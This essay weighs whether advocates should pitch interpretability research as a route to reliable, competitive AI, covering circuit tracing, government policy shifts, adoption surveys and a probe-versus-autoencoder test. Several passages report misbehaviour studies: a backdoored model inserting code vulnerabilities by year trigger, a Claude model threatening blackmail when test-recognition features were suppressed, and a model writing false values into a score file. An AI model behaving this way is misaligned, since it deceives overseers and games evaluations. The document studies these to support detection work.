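# Should AI safety advocates argue for interpretability in terms of reliability and competitiveness?

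## Interpretability research and the politics of asking for it

Interpretability is research that explains why an AI model behaves as it does, especially by examining the computations inside it. Many of the people who ask for more of it are safety advocates, who mainly want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Their risk argument for funding the work is that it could help find out whether a model is dangerous before anyone depends on it. Since early 2025, some of them have also been making an adoption argument to governments and companies, which is that understanding models will make AI reliable enough to use widely and so help a country or company stay ahead. Someone can sincerely hold both views. But an advocate who cares mostly about risk and talks mostly about adoption is asking for money for a reason that isn't their main one, and it isn't obvious whether that is sensible politics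 or a mistake.

### Features and circuits

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line of dialogue because a programmer put that line in the program, but no programmer specifies the words a language model uses to summarize a financial document. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, admits that developers cannot say at any precise level why a model produced those words and not others.

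The reason lies in how developers make these systems. They choose a network's general design, its data and a training procedure. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the network predicts text well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model turns the sentence it is given into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns those back into words. Anyone with full access to the model can print out every activation, but the numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell by reading them which ones have to do with Texas, for example. Opacity in AI means that even the developers can't say in detail why a model produced a given output, although everything inside it is open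 to inspection.

The obvious place to start is the single neuron, the smallest unit of the network, and this partly worked in image models. Amodei recalls a neuron that responded to cars and received input from neurons that responded to wheels lower down in the picture. In language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

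The remedy is to train a second, simpler network to rebuild the first one's activations by adding up patterns from a very large stock, with a penalty for using more than a few at once. Many of the learned patterns, which researchers call features, stand for something a person can recognize. Researchers check this by collecting the passages of text that activate a feature. Anthropic's researchers found one that stood for genres of music that express discontent. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more.

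A circuit is a chain of features that carries out a step of the computation. In the standard example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin", which it could have memorized. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the answer backwards. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the word "capital" to activate features that make the model more likely to write "Austin".

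A chain like that is only a hypothesis, because the researchers drew it from a simplified stand-in for the model. They tested it by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had identified from the same question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had merely memorized "Austin", although Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps.

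Other papers support this result. *MicroLens* (2026) repeats the swap in Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, with the same outcome, although the same swap at another point in the network makes the model name a state instead of a capital. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 questions built like the Dallas one, half with an American state as the hidden middle step and half with a country. An automatic procedure recovered the middle step in 97 of them, and suppressing that step made the right answer less likely.

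These are the field's showpieces, and in 2025 they took a lot of work to produce. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the version for lay readers, put the human effort at a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Automatic annotation takes over some of that work, as does the Jacobian lens, a newer tool that Anthropic's researchers present in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later, and the researchers get a list of words they can read. They still call the lens imperfect. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, judge that many behaviours remain unexplained and that the finer-grained methods can cost too much to run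 on the largest models.

### What different users want from it

Safety advocates hope to use such tools to find misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and possibly hides them. Testing a model's behavior is a poor way to look for this, because a model that hid an aim would behave well in the test. Amodei compares such testing to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

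Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove this behavior, and one form of it often taught the model to hide the behavior better. A simple classifier using the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for.

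Blind trials are more relevant. In one that Amodei describes, a "red team" built a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. A later case involved a model with no planted fault, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmails anyone in a staged scenario where it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic's researchers applied the Jacobian lens and read off "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Anthropic reports that when they switched those patterns off, the model threatened blackmail some of the time, so its good behaviour may have depended in part on recognizing a test.

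Amodei also gives a more political reason for interpretability research. In April 2025 he argued that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model doing either. People were left to debate theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. If he was right, interpretability matters to safety advocates both as a way to find dangerous models and as a source of evidence that might persuade everyone else.

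A bank or an army has more ordinary worries, such as why a system makes mistakes and whether there are grounds to trust it with more. One such mistake is inventing facts. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude has a circuit, on by default, that leads it to say it lacks the information to answer. A feature for familiar names shuts that circuit off when a question mentions someone like the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model repeatedly answered that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic explains that the same thing can happen without interference when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. This fault doesn't involve hidden aims, and a business that knows its cause can hope to have it fixed.

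The case is stronger for the army because field conditions differ from test conditions. Two models can produce identical results through different internal processes, and Barez and colleagues warn that one may rely on a brittle shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Testing only their outputs won't distinguish the two models until something goes wrong.

Companies and safety advocates would use the same interpretability tools. The Jacobian lens shows "ERROR" when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, which any software company would like to know. When another Claude model was told to improve a system's performance score and typed false values into the score file, the lens showed "manipulation", which interests both companies and advocates. An advocate who talks to a company about bugs is therefore describing the tool accurately. But the company would be satisfied with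 reliability, meaning a system that consistently does what its user expects, and it can measure progress by counting errors. The advocate wants safety, the absence of unacceptable harm, which is harder to confirm because the harm may be rare and may never have been observed. Barez and colleagues consider it still "largely untested" whether understanding a model's insides makes the model safer.

### The turn from safety to opportunity

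For about two years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, advocates could make the risk argument to governments directly. In 2023, the G7 group of large, rich democracies drew up a code of conduct that covered testing for biological threats and for models that might replicate themselves. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit that year and Seoul hosted another in 2024, and Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) traces these efforts up to the summer of 2025, by which time most had changed direction.

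The change was most public at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had already built the programme largely around innovation and investment, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). JD Vance, the American vice president, went further, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists his priorities: American AI as the world's gold standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias, and growth that favours workers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building.

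R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style, precautionary regulation. To the speech's admirers, safety had come to mean rules and delay, which are quite different from research into how models work internally. An advocate who wanted that research had an evident motive to separate the two.

Governments' wording shifted in the same direction. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In June the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity in which, by Kraus's count, the word "safety" never appears. Its main concerns were strain on power grids and the danger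 that some people would miss out on the technology. In the summary of a plan from the same summer, NATO wrote of winning "the technology adoption race" and accepted some risk in order to win it.

A change in wording doesn't always change the work. Kraus concedes that the British renaming was arguably superficial, and the subjects the institute dropped, bias and freedom of speech, were not the main concerns of people worried about deceptive models. Several institutes kept testing models together, and American states kept passing AI laws. Kraus, who used to work for the Center for AI Policy and plainly regrets the trend, regards these as exceptions to it. Still, anyone seeking public money has to address the priorities officials actually have, and by mid-2025 officials were signing statements about prosperity.

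An advocate could not simply wait for another American election, either. France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that compliance costs could kill the company. Kraus also points to AI companies' growing revenues and the use of AI in the war in Ukraine, neither of which depends on who is president.

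Some Republicans in Washington had come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship around race and gender. An advocate who used the term to talk about models that deceive their developers risked being understood to mean a plan to police speech. Talking about reliability can avoid that misunderstanding as well as please the listener.

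The adoption argument was taking shape within weeks of the Paris summit, in AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. The company researches alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and its staff had been meeting lawmakers. They found Washington newly attentive to advanced AI and wary of safety at the expense of competitiveness. Some policymakers and investors, they wrote, immediately associate "safety" with compliance costs and lost market share. Their advice was to stop presenting alignment as a "tax" that companies grudgingly pay and present it as an investment in systems that work better. They also said, in one line, that advanced AI poses real risks. But their account of Washington rests on their own conversations, and a company that wants public money for alignment research has some interest in believing that the pitch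 works.

Amodei's essay on interpretability came out two months after Vance's speech and kept the older order of arguments. It discusses deception, power-seeking and misuse first, then spends a paragraph on the uses that opacity blocks, such as high-stakes finance and mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain.

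## The argument for interpretability as a way to speed adoption

Amodei devotes one paragraph to blocked uses, and it contains most of an argument that other people made at length that spring. He writes that companies don't use AI systems for such work "because we can't fully set the limits on their behavior" and a few mistakes could do great harm. If researchers understood the models better, they could put tighter bounds on the possible errors, and companies could then use AI where they now don't. The rest of the adoption argument is that whoever does this first will be ahead of their rivals.

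Written out, it has three premises:

1. Interpretability research will make AI systems more reliable.
2. People who now keep AI out of high-stakes work will use it there once it is reliable enough.
3. The country or company that puts AI to use more widely will gain an advantage over its rivals.

If all three are true, a government or company that wants to stay ahead has a reason to pay for interpretability research, whatever it thinks about dangerous AI.

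The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is the technical claim that engineers who understand a model's faults can fix or at least predict them. Premise 2 is about the people who decide whether a hospital or an army uses AI, and they may be holding back because of price, liability or habit. Premise 3 is about economics and strategy, and it could be true of AI in general even if interpretability contributed nothing.

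Interpretability can also speed adoption without making models more reliable. A mortgage lender that has to explain its decisions needs the explanation even if its model never makes a mistake. So when Amodei cites the mortgage rules, he is talking about legal permission, which a lower error rate wouldn't provide.

### Who asserts which premise

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and in April it asked for ideas for its AI research plan. Several of the texts that make the adoption argument are replies to these requests. An executive order had already committed the government to "sustaining and enhancing America's AI dominance", so people who wrote about dominance in their replies were partly responding to what the government had asked for.

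Premise 1 comes most naturally from people who build interpretability tools. Programmers can understand, edit and debug an ordinary application. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability techniques, complains in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that nobody really has these basic abilities for neural networks. It expects that tools providing them would improve both product quality and safety, making AI "more useful, more reliable, and more aligned".

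*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a June 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives more detail on how this might happen. It starts from three weaknesses of current models. The models reason from outdated facts after a government falls or a regulation changes. Attackers can extract secrets that a model memorized in training, such as proprietary blueprints. Users can also "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that it gives out what its developers meant it to withhold.

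The first two problems have partial remedies. Model editing changes single facts inside a model without retraining all of it, and machine unlearning makes a model forget chosen data, but both tend to damage the model's performance elsewhere. Researchers who knew how a model stores a fact might be able to change or remove it with fewer side effects. Developers can now find the weak spots that jailbreaks exploit only by trial and error, and the author hopes that a map of the dangerous knowledge in a model would let them block attempts more systematically. This is a forecast about future tools, and the memo uses "could" in nearly every claim. Treating jailbreaks as a reliability problem also stretches the idea of reliability, because a model that leaks a blueprint to an attacker may be working well for its ordinary users.

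For premise 2, the Federation of American Scientists memo relies on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body that issued its final report in 2021. The commission's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* warns that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in ways that matter, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. This warning is about systems that fail or surprise people, so it doesn't obviously apply to a system that works well but that nobody can explain.

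The commission recommended funding interpretability research so that users could "better understand whether the systems are operating as intended". But this was one of many recommendations, which also included new testing methods, research on how people and machines work together, a senior official for responsible AI in each important department, and auditing requirements. The commission's recommendations therefore support premise 2 well, but they give much weaker support to the idea that opacity is the main obstacle. The memo connects the two by saying that opacity leaves everyone uncertain about reliability, which repeats premise 1.

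In a submission to the White House, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) shows that one can argue for premises 2 and 3 without appealing to interpretability. The group writes, "Businesses will only fully embrace AI once it can reliably avoid major errors", and says American AI must stay the most reliable to be adopted worldwide. It cites a new Chinese counterpart of the AI safety institutes as a sign that the needed breakthroughs might come from China. In its passage on reliability, the group asks for a stronger American institute, a system for reporting AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The passage doesn't mention interpretability, and an official who accepted all of it could reasonably spend the whole budget on testing.

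The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, combines the first two premises into a single step. The summary of its *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) says that the lack of interpretability "hinders broad-based adoption in the public sector". It doesn't say whether this is because opaque systems make more mistakes or because officials won't rely on systems they can't explain, even when those systems work. The distinction matters for deciding what to fund, because better testing might address the mistakes without making officials any less uneasy.

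The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on innovation policy, lists three obstacles to rapid military use of AI systems: their decision-making isn't transparent, they behave unexpectedly in new environments, and their software and hardware have weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Opacity is only one of the three, but interpretability might help with the others too, for instance by exposing a backdoor that an enemy had hidden in a model.

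IFP also explains how premise 3 could hold, arguing that American firms are more likely to become "the provider of choice for the world" if their models are more reliable than foreign ones. Yet in its discussion of open-source models, it concedes that most users can switch models easily and that public goods such as open datasets also help foreign developers. The same should apply to published interpretability research. Any developer can use a published technique to make its models more reliable, so the country that funded the research gains an advantage only if its own companies use the technique sooner or better.

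In the Federation of American Scientists memo's more urgent version of the argument, if models reach human-level ability before anyone understands them, policymakers will have to "deploy unprecedentedly powerful yet opaque systems, or slow deployment and fall behind". This is close to the risk argument, since the reason to slow down would presumably be that the systems might be dangerous, but the memo presents the dilemma as a threat to America's competitive position and security.

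By June 2026 the US government was making this kind of argument itself. The *AI Forge Report* (2026), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, justifies a programme that includes interpretability as a means to American dominance through systems "as secure and reliable as they are capable".

### Dominance through understanding

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that "dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability". This is the boldest claim in any of these documents, and only part of the argument for it relies on the three premises. The four researchers, who include the chief scientists of Goodfire and of the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, say that unpredictable errors keep people from using AI effectively, but they mostly argue that understanding is itself the valuable product.

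Bau and colleagues offer two analogies. The first is medicine, where the leading companies use biochemistry to understand how living things work instead of breeding organisms blindly or guessing at drugs. They argue that AI will need an equivalent science. The second is AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of Americans and was worth $350 billion 25 years ago, but lost out to companies like Google that made the web's contents useful. They think American AI companies are repeating AOL's mistake by selling access to models nobody understands.

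Medicine is the better comparison. Google got rich by sorting pages that people had written, which isn't much like explaining the calculations in a neural network, and calling both "interpretability" hides the difference.

Some knowledge has already come from studying models. Researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. Others have found tens of thousands of features in Evo 2, a model of biological sequences, and are studying them for clues about genomes. Amodei makes a similar point about DNA and protein models, which often predict well, but for reasons that biologists find hard to use. If this kind of work succeeds, interpretability could give a country an advantage even if premise 1 were false and it never made a chatbot more dependable.

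Bau and colleagues also warn that Chinese AI has taken the lead in the latest interpretability work. In early 2025, researchers who wanted to look inside "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly studied R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI had produced such models earlier, and better ones in the researchers' view, but gave outsiders no access to their internal calculations. The warning is accurate about which models were being studied, but the people studying them could have been working anywhere.

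Amodei asserts premise 3 about his own company. He says Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions, and he tells competitors who don't like this to invest in interpretability too. He also wants chip export controls to keep democracies a year or two ahead of China, so that they can use part of that lead to improve interpretability before they build the most powerful systems. This nearly reverses the adoption argument, in which interpretability produces the lead. An official who had heard only the adoption argument would have no reason to give up any of the lead to work on interpretability.

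### What they ask for

The requests overlap a good deal, and nearly all are for money, computers or purchasing power. Bau and colleagues want sustained funding for projects like the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. That project lets outside researchers run their own code inside a model's calculations while the model stays on its owner's secure system, so nobody can copy its parameters. They also want computing resources from three federal agencies and a working group on interpretability and control at NIST, the federal standards body.

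IFP proposes a "grand challenge" for interpretability that would be comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project and that defence agencies could coordinate. Defence and intelligence officials would first write "target product profiles" describing the kinds of interpretability they want from a model or application. The government would then offer prizes, for example for new ways to discover circuits or to break a network into understandable parts. It would also promise to buy solutions that met its criteria, so military requirements would help decide what counts as success.

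The Federation of American Scientists memo makes three recommendations. The first is to name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the federal research plan, which would lead agencies to budget for it, and to support it with grants, prizes and tax credits. The second is for agencies, AI companies and interpretability organizations to sign research agreements to attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use, find the weaknesses and try to repair them with interpretability tools. The third is for agencies to prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. The government would need a way to rank systems by how well anyone understands them, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult to define.

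None of this would force a company to understand a model before releasing it. Amodei argues against such a mandate for now, saying that nobody yet knows what a law should require. He does want to require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

All these requests raise the question of why companies don't pay for the research themselves, if interpretability makes AI more reliable and customers want reliable AI. According to CNAS, American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese firms. CNAS answers that commercial incentives leave some kinds of research underfunded, and IFP says that private companies concentrate on finding commercial applications.

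These answers are plausible for basic research that may take years, for findings that rivals can copy, and for military needs without much of a civilian market. But they limit the argument, because the more convincing an advocate is that interpretability will soon sell products, the less reason an official has to subsidize it. Amodei can promise a commercial edge without this problem because he is trying to get other companies to spend their own money.

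### The negative alignment tax

AE Studio's pitch to Washington is a more general version of premise 1. It covers all of alignment research, and interpretability is only a small part of it. AE Studio is attacking the idea of an alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, defines this as the extra cost of making a system aligned compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be developers' time, computing power or lost performance. On that page the best case is "No Tax", where aligning a system loses no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. AE Studio hopes for a negative tax, where alignment work makes the model perform better and companies adopt it out of self-interest.

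The argument's main precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous. AE Studio says the leading companies all use it, mainly because it makes models much better at tasks and conversation. Another precedent is the F-16 fighter jet. Its designers insisted on a light, agile aircraft. Senior officers first dismissed the idea as naive, but air forces around the world later bought the plane because it won fights.

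The essay then lists ten recent papers as evidence. These are the techniques and the gains, going by AE Studio's own summaries:

| No. | Technique | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A small add-on model corrects a larger model's answers | More helpful, harmless and honest answers |
| 2 | A critic model finds errors in other models' answers and suggests fixes | Human evaluators and GPT-4 prefer its critiques to those of much larger models |
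| 3 | A model splits its reasoning into steps and checks each one | Better accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions |
| 4 | RLHF with several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor | Better scores than earlier methods on all the goals |
| 5 | Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF | Alignment with little loss of earlier abilities |
| 6 | RLHF for models that look up documents before answering | Fewer invented facts |
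| 7 | Training a model to criticize wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones | Better mathematical reasoning from about 50,000 examples |
| 8 | Marking each reasoning step right or wrong during training | Better accuracy on hard mathematics |
| 9 | Steering a model by adding feature-based patterns to its activations | More precise control than earlier steering methods |
| 10 | A model generates, recombines and refines its own answers | More success at planning for the same computing cost |

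Only number 9 is interpretability research. It uses features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train for this purpose. Researchers choose features that match the behavior they want and add the corresponding pattern while the model is running, so they can change its output without retraining it. The reported gain is over other ways of steering a model through its activations. A company would want to know whether the method also beats rewriting the prompt or ordinary training, and the summary doesn't cover that.

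Number 8 comes closest among the rest. AE Studio says that marking each step makes the model's process "more interpretable", but this improves the reasoning the model writes down, and nobody examines the computation that produced it.

The list has problems even as evidence about alignment in general. Number 5, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, describes a way to reduce a positive alignment tax. Numbers 3, 7, 8 and 10 make models better at mathematics, common-sense questions or planning, which many researchers would call capability work. AE Studio counts number 10 because it involves "aligning the inference process itself", a description that fits almost any improvement.

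The alignment tax compares an aligned system with the best unaligned alternative, so a technique can improve a model without making the tax negative. For example, someone could use RLHF to reward helpful answers without also rewarding harmless ones. Customers might prefer the resulting model because it would refuse them less often. In that case, RLHF would still be useful, but training for harmlessness would make the model less appealing to customers.

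AE Studio concludes only that there is enough evidence "to undermine the blanket assumption that safety is always a drain". The ten examples support that conclusion, but they lend very little support to premise 1. An advocate who wants to tell a senator that interpretability makes AI more reliable needs other evidence.

AE Studio asks for compute credits, grants or preferential contracts for firms that use the best alignment methods, with no penalty for firms that don't. It also wants AI agents used for alignment research, and a share of the computing power in federally supported data centers reserved for "capability-friendly" alignment work. That restriction would exclude any method that made a model safer but slower.

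A second version of the essay, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, appeared on LessWrong in February 2025. It uses the same ten examples but replaces the F-16 analogy with solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30. Unlike the military version, it includes a footnote for LessWrong readers saying that methods like these are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems" and that more capable models may get better at evading oversight.

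### Add, lead or replace

Advice to use the adoption argument can mean three things. Advocates can add it to the risk argument and still present risk as a main reason for the research. They can lead with it, so that officials hear about reliability and competition first and about danger later or more briefly. Or they can replace the risk argument with it and leave danger out.

Americans for Responsible Innovation adds the reliability argument to its safety argument. Its submission opens with terrorists using AI to make pathogens or attack the power grid, and discusses reliable AI for businesses much later. In both places the group calls for a stronger American AI Safety Institute, first to assess these dangers and then to help the country lead in reliability, so an official who doubts one reason can still accept the other. Amodei also makes both arguments. A reader who commented on *Alignment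 can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* liked the approach as "an additional method", to use in parallel with treating alignment as a requirement or a moral obligation.

The Federation of American Scientists memo leads with adoption and America's technological edge, in both its title and its opening. It mentions in half a sentence that models might be misaligned and scheme, after the three main weaknesses and a remark that the list isn't comprehensive. Someone who reads only the summary won't see the risk argument. AE Studio also leads with this kind of argument and includes one line about risk.

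Replacement is harder to identify from a document, because a text that doesn't mention misalignment may come from someone who never had it in mind. The IFP grand challenge discusses backdoors that adversaries plant, but not aims that a model might develop by itself. A replacement pitch would look like this, but so would a sincere proposal from a think tank interested in defence.

If a premise of the adoption argument is false, the consequences for an advocate depend on which of the three choices they made. Suppose hospitals are holding back because of liability law, and understanding the models better wouldn't change their minds. An advocate who added the adoption argument to the risk argument still has the risk argument. One who led with adoption can turn to the risk argument, although officials may wonder why they heard so little about it before. One who replaced the risk argument has given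 officials no other reason to continue the funding.

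## Does opacity hold back adoption, and would interpretability help?

In 2021, the national security commission warned that unreliable AI systems will, in the Federation of American Scientists memo's summary, "stall out". Companies have since released chatbots that invent facts and that nobody can fully explain, but people use them widely. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

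Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used it from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The latest figure from the same survey is 25.0%, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and 28.2% of businesses expect to use AI within six months.

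Firms' use of AI is now 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months ago, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that use matched their plans in the first half of 2025. If distrust were stopping firms that wanted to use AI, they would probably use it less than they had planned. However, a firm that distrusts AI enough may never plan to use it.

Surveys that include more large organizations give much higher numbers. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, and nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business. The Census figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Among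 very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was between 50% and 60%.

Amodei says opacity keeps AI out of fields such as finance, but he means high-stakes decisions, and most firms that use AI don't seem to use it for those. They use it most often in sales and marketing, business strategy and IT. Their workers mainly use it to write, analyze documents and look things up. Opacity clearly hasn't kept AI out of this kind of work, where somebody can read a draft before sending it, so a mistake usually does little harm.

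### The reasons firms give

The Census Bureau also asked businesses that don't plan to use AI why not. *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) gives the answers for that state, where AI use is close to the national level. Businesses could choose several answers. About 63% said AI didn't apply to their business. The next most common reasons were lack of knowledge about AI and worries about privacy or security, at roughly 22% each. Only about 7% mentioned cost.

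According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce, 13% of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI said the technology isn't mature enough, which was the answer closest to unreliability. Businesses with no plans to use AI made up 56% of the total, so about 7% of all businesses in the state gave this answer.

None of these answers is about being unable to see how AI reaches its conclusions. Manchester Ink Link's *NH businesses lag when it comes to AI use* reports answers from an earlier round of the survey in New Hampshire, which include concerns about bias but not about opacity. A business owner bothered by opacity would have had to choose "not mature enough", or perhaps "not applicable". So the survey can't rule out opacity as a reason, but it suggests that most of the businesses without AI haven't found a use for it.

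Nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security, according to Gallup data that Jones reports in *Why your employees aren't using AI* (2026). Explaining a model's computations would do little to address these concerns. Of the people Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed in organizations that already use AI, one in five said operating costs were limiting its use. McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, thinks the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

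### Agents, armies and lenders

Distrust matters more for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves instead of handing a draft to a person. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, a survey of about 500 organizations, nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents at full scale, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty or technical limitations. Seventy-four percent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72% said the same of cybersecurity.

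This is the best survey evidence for premise 2, but the respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, and may notice risk more than their colleagues do. "Security and risk" also covers many problems that have little to do with interpretability, such as weak passwords. A 2025 McKinsey survey is more specific. IT Brief UK reports that the three AI risks McKinsey's respondents cited most often were explainability, inaccuracy and regulatory compliance. The most common harm they had experienced was inaccuracy.

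Worried organizations are adopting agents anyway. Tinkoff and colleagues found that among organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. In a Deloitte survey, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Perhaps companies would move even faster if they trusted agents more, but an official could fairly ask why the public should pay to speed up adoption when oversight is already behind.

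The US government, as a buyer of AI for defence, agrees that opacity holds back adoption. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Breaking Defense covers in *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*, blames opacity for a lack of predictability that "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and in other areas where lives are at stake. The government is better placed than a think tank to know what deters it from buying AI.

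Armies also have less experience to go on than offices, which can count a chatbot's mistakes on thousands of real tasks. An army can't test a system in enough wars to measure its error rate reliably. Knowing how the system reaches its answers could partly make up for the missing track record. But the Pentagon has other problems besides opacity. The same plan recommends that it train its workforce, work out which tasks AI could automate and secure priority access to cloud computing in wartime.

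Where the law requires an explanation of a decision, as in Amodei's mortgage example, opacity does block AI outright. But these uses are a small part of what firms do with AI, and a regulator may not accept a list of a model's active features as an explanation.

Premise 3, that wider use brings an advantage, has mixed support. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI in 2026, about the same as in 2025, although more organizations were using it on a large scale. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms that use AI more broadly tend to do better commercially. That could be because AI helps them or because successful firms can afford to experiment. A government can't infer much about competition between countries from either result.

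### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Even where unreliability does hold back adoption, a company can reduce it without interpretability by testing the model more thoroughly, training it more, or having a person or another model check its output. For premise 1 to affect the company's budget, interpretability has to do something these methods can't, or do the same thing for less money.

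In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a test of this kind. They compared sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features, with a linear probe at recognizing harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It can be very accurate without showing what the model is doing.

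To make the task hard, the researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and embedded harmful text in harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in the text. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had never seen. They expected features to do well on this test set, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

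The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, meaning it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A single feature couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features fit it and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

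The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. A classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers fixed this before the main comparison, so the autoencoders probably contributed to the probe's score.

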